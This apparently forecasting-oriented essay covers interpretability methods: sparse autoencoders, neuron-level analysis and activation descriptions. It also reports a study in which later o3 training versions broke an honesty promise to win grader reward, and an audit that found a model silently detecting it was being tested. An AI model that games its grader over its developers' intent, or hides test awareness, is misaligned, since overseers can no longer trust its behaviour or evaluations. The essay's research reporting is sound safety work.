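The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features, and λ sets its weight. In the example above, an ideal SAE would recover three features from two neurons. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and label the feature.

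SAEs became popular partly because they need no labelled examples, so they might reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Interpreting individual neurons also looked hopeless. When Anthropic rated how interpretable the neurons of a small language model were in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In 2024 the company used SAEs to extract millions of features from one of its commercial models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on Meta's Llama 3 and used its features to change the model's answers. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

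### The signals of 2025

Specialists already knew of several anomalies by the start of 2025. A feature that seemed to represent one concept could split into several in a larger sparse autoencoder. A general feature could also fail to respond to some of its own examples because a narrower feature responded instead. Sharkey traces these findings to papers from 2023 and 2024. Most researchers treated the anomalies as puzzles and published improved designs.

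In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more demanding test. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler methods could not. They chose the task of recognising when a user's request to a chat model had a harmful purpose.

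The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar kinds of request, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the examples. They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including harmless requests that looked harmful and disguised harmful ones.

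Even on unfamiliar requests, the ordinary probe scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 did well on familiar requests but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Additional training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost information. An ordinary probe that used an SAE's reconstruction did about 0.002 worse on familiar requests, but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones.

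The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because an SAE feature had shown the team that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and fixing this mistake helped the ordinary probe too. Smith and colleagues wrote that their result alone would not have made them change direction. But other teams had reported similar disappointments on other tasks, and good results against strong competing methods were rare. Smith's team gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, though they did not call it useless.

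Three months later Sharkey declared a crisis. He listed seven anomalies and described Smith and colleagues' report as the last straw. He may have been more willing than most to see a crisis, because his team was developing a possible successor, parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. But he applied Kuhn's symptoms of crisis before he knew the outcome, which few people have done.

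### From understanding to usefulness

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which argued that researchers should measure their progress on practical safety tasks instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. This was a change in what counts as a good result, and Kuhn considered such standards part of a paradigm. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a network's interior. If both face the same test, it argues, research will survive by passing that test rather than by explaining the most.

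In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. Researchers at Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Critics worry that the descriptions can contain fabrications. Kantamneni had earlier led one of the studies in which SAEs failed to beat simple probes, so at least one of the researchers who documented the problems with SAEs went on to help build an alternative.

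### Back to neurons

Some researchers meanwhile returned to studying neurons, which the field had abandoned as units of analysis. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that a language model's computations involve about as few neurons as SAE features. This removed one of the main reasons for training an SAE.

The idea attracted much more attention in October, when Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence. He had helped find the famous examples. He now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects V-shapes. He blames the image network's other confusing neurons on an outdated design, and says that when he improved the design without changing the network's size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in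 the last layer became easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

A comparison on an older model better shows why the picture changed. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with modern AI tools, he judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. The network is the same, so the difference must come from the tools and from what counts as interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the old and new percentages do not measure the same thing.

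Two more detailed studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations in another Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Their work came from an Anthropic programme, so the evidence that neurons are interpretable does not come only from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability.

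Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and took part in the 2025 tests of SAEs, was not persuaded. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that researchers can get a complete picture this way, since a neuron that looks harmless might combine with others to do something dangerous.

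The practical results are also mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also did worse in a similar comparison in 2025. Finding neurons doesn't require training a second network, which is an advantage over SAEs, but anyone who gave up SAEs because of that comparison has reason to be cautious about neurons too.

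### What an observer in early 2025 could have known

An observer in April 2025 could reasonably have predicted that SAEs would lose their special status. Their problems were public, a leading team had cut back its work on them, and they had failed in comparisons on several tasks. But they had been prominent for only about 18 months, so Lindy's law alone would have given them an even chance of losing that status by October 2026. The negative results justified a higher probability, though one case can't show how much higher.

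The reputation of SAEs has fallen more than their use. Shone and Dunlap wrote in November 2026 that most interpretability tools still relied on learned features such as those of SAEs, on directions in a network's activations, or on models that describe activations in words, and that few used neurons. A forecast that researchers would stop treating SAEs as the main way to understand networks has come true, but the predicted takeover by a single new method has not happened.

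The direction was much harder to predict. Smith and colleagues planned to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret reasoning models. Sharkey hoped for parameter decomposition but said it was not yet a new wave. Neither mentioned a return to neurons. Even Goodfire published three pieces on the geometry of networks' internal representations in May 2026, five months before Cammarata's essay.

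Yet Tigges and colleagues cite researchers who kept studying neurons from 2021 onwards, while most of the field worked on SAEs. In AI's larger shifts, too, the successor had usually existed for years as a minority approach. An observer could have listed neurons among the candidates, but had no strong reason to rank them first.

If Cammarata is right, the case also shows that a crisis can push a field in the wrong direction. According to Sharkey's history, confusing neurons ended the first wave and led researchers to SAEs, but Cammarata says many of those neurons were not confusing after all. Similarly, an anomaly in the moon's orbit turned out to be an error in astronomers' mathematics. Astronomers had mostly kept Newton's law in the meantime, whereas interpretability researchers changed their method. A forecaster who saw trouble in 2020 would have been right to predict a shift, and might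 then have had to predict a partial return.

### A failure that researchers predicted

Researchers described the main weakness of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, long before they could measure it in language models. In this method, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores the model's attempts. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues warned that a system might earn high scores without doing what its designers wanted. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes. Simple programs had already exploited badly chosen goals, but none could understand that it had a grader.

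A more capable model might learn to do whatever its grader rewards, even when its developers intended something else. Suppose the grader rewards the intended behaviour on 95% of tasks and something else on the other 5%. A model that always does what its developers intend is rewarded on 95% of tasks, while one that always does what the grader rewards is rewarded on all of them, so training favours the second model. If the grader were perfect, both models would score 100% and training would favour neither.

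This was a presumptive anomaly, a failure that theory predicts for a technology that still works well. Ten years later, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found strong evidence of it. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Their method creates a disagreement between the grader and the developers:

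1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents which imply that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Train the other on documents that imply the reverse.
3. Give both copies a coding task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
4. Compare how often they break it.

They put the information in training documents because a capable model might disbelieve it in a prompt, or recognise the prompt as a test.

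| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage is based on about 300 attempts, so the growth in the difference is far too large to be chance. Nor does it seem to arise simply because later versions absorb documents better and follow whatever preferences they read about. In 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, Højmark and colleagues found that the models became more inclined to follow the grader over users or developers, while their choices between two parties other than the grader changed little. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

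These results come mainly from one series of models, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The o3 versions also had not gone through the safety training that released models receive. That training might not solve the problem, though. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add examples where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those examples too.

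Developers have expanded training by reward rather than replacing it, because it produced reasoning models. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training so that the behaviour the grader rewards is closer to what the developers asked for. This repairs the existing method, though Højmark and colleagues note that it can still have undesirable effects.

The 2016 prediction was right about the failure, but no new training method followed within ten years. Aeronautical engineers had the gas turbine as an alternative, but nobody has shown that another way of training would produce equally capable models without this weakness. The weakness also does little commercial damage as long as answers that please the grader usually help the customer.

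### Failures that are hard to see

When a method falls behind in capability research, the gap is usually public, as it was between AlexNet and the other entries in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Safety methods, however, can fail while their usual measurements look good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading SAE designs found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, the researchers could have measured only the quality of the reconstructions.

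Researchers can also mislead themselves. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni's team recalls that SAEs repeatedly seemed to do well until the team looked hard for a good alternative, and then the advantage disappeared. Reward-seeking is even harder to notice, because a model that pursues a good grade behaves the same in most situations as one that tries to help. In general, tests of behaviour also lose value as models become able to recognise them.

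The lack of a crisis signal is therefore weaker evidence of health in safety research than in capability research. A forecaster would learn more by watching for new tests that have known answers or compare a method with strong competitors, since such tests exposed the problems above. SAEs lost much of their standing within a few months of being tested this way. A safety method that has never faced such a test may be sound, or it may have problems that haven't been exposed yet, as SAEs did in 2024.

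### When capabilities change

Some changes in safety research follow changes in what AI can do. Smith and colleagues put reasoning models on their list of new subjects about six months after OpenAI released the first well-known one. Reinforcement learning made those models possible, and additional reinforcement learning made the o3 versions more likely to side with the grader. An observer who had read the 2016 warning could have predicted in late 2024 that reward-seeking would become a more urgent topic, without needing any sign of discontent among safety researchers.

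New capabilities can also make an old safety method practical. Cammarata's approach depends on AI agents that run large numbers of experiments on neurons, which the tools of 2023 could not do. Mowshowitz quotes a response to Cammarata's essay from an anonymous OpenAI employee who writes as "roon": "we can start making alignment into a 'normal science'". Mowshowitz thought the excitement was excessive. Even if he is right, AI agents that can run these experiments probably did more to revive the study of neurons than disappointment with SAEs did.

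But not every change in safety research comes from capability research. The tests that weakened the case for SAEs used Gemma 2, an ordinary language model without any new kind of reasoning, and the method that performed best was older and simpler. A change in network design also may not force a change in safety methods. Kimi K3 replaces part of the transformer's usual attention mechanism, yet Cammarata reports that its neurons are about as easy to interpret as those of other models.

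A shift is more likely to disrupt safety research if it removes something researchers rely on. Much of the evidence about how reasoning models make decisions comes from the text they write before answering. GPT-6 Astra can probably already do some fairly long tasks without writing such text. If developers moved to systems that did most of their thinking internally, safety researchers would need other ways to follow it. A forecaster could predict this need as soon as the move began, without knowing whether neurons, verbal descriptions of activations or something else would work best.
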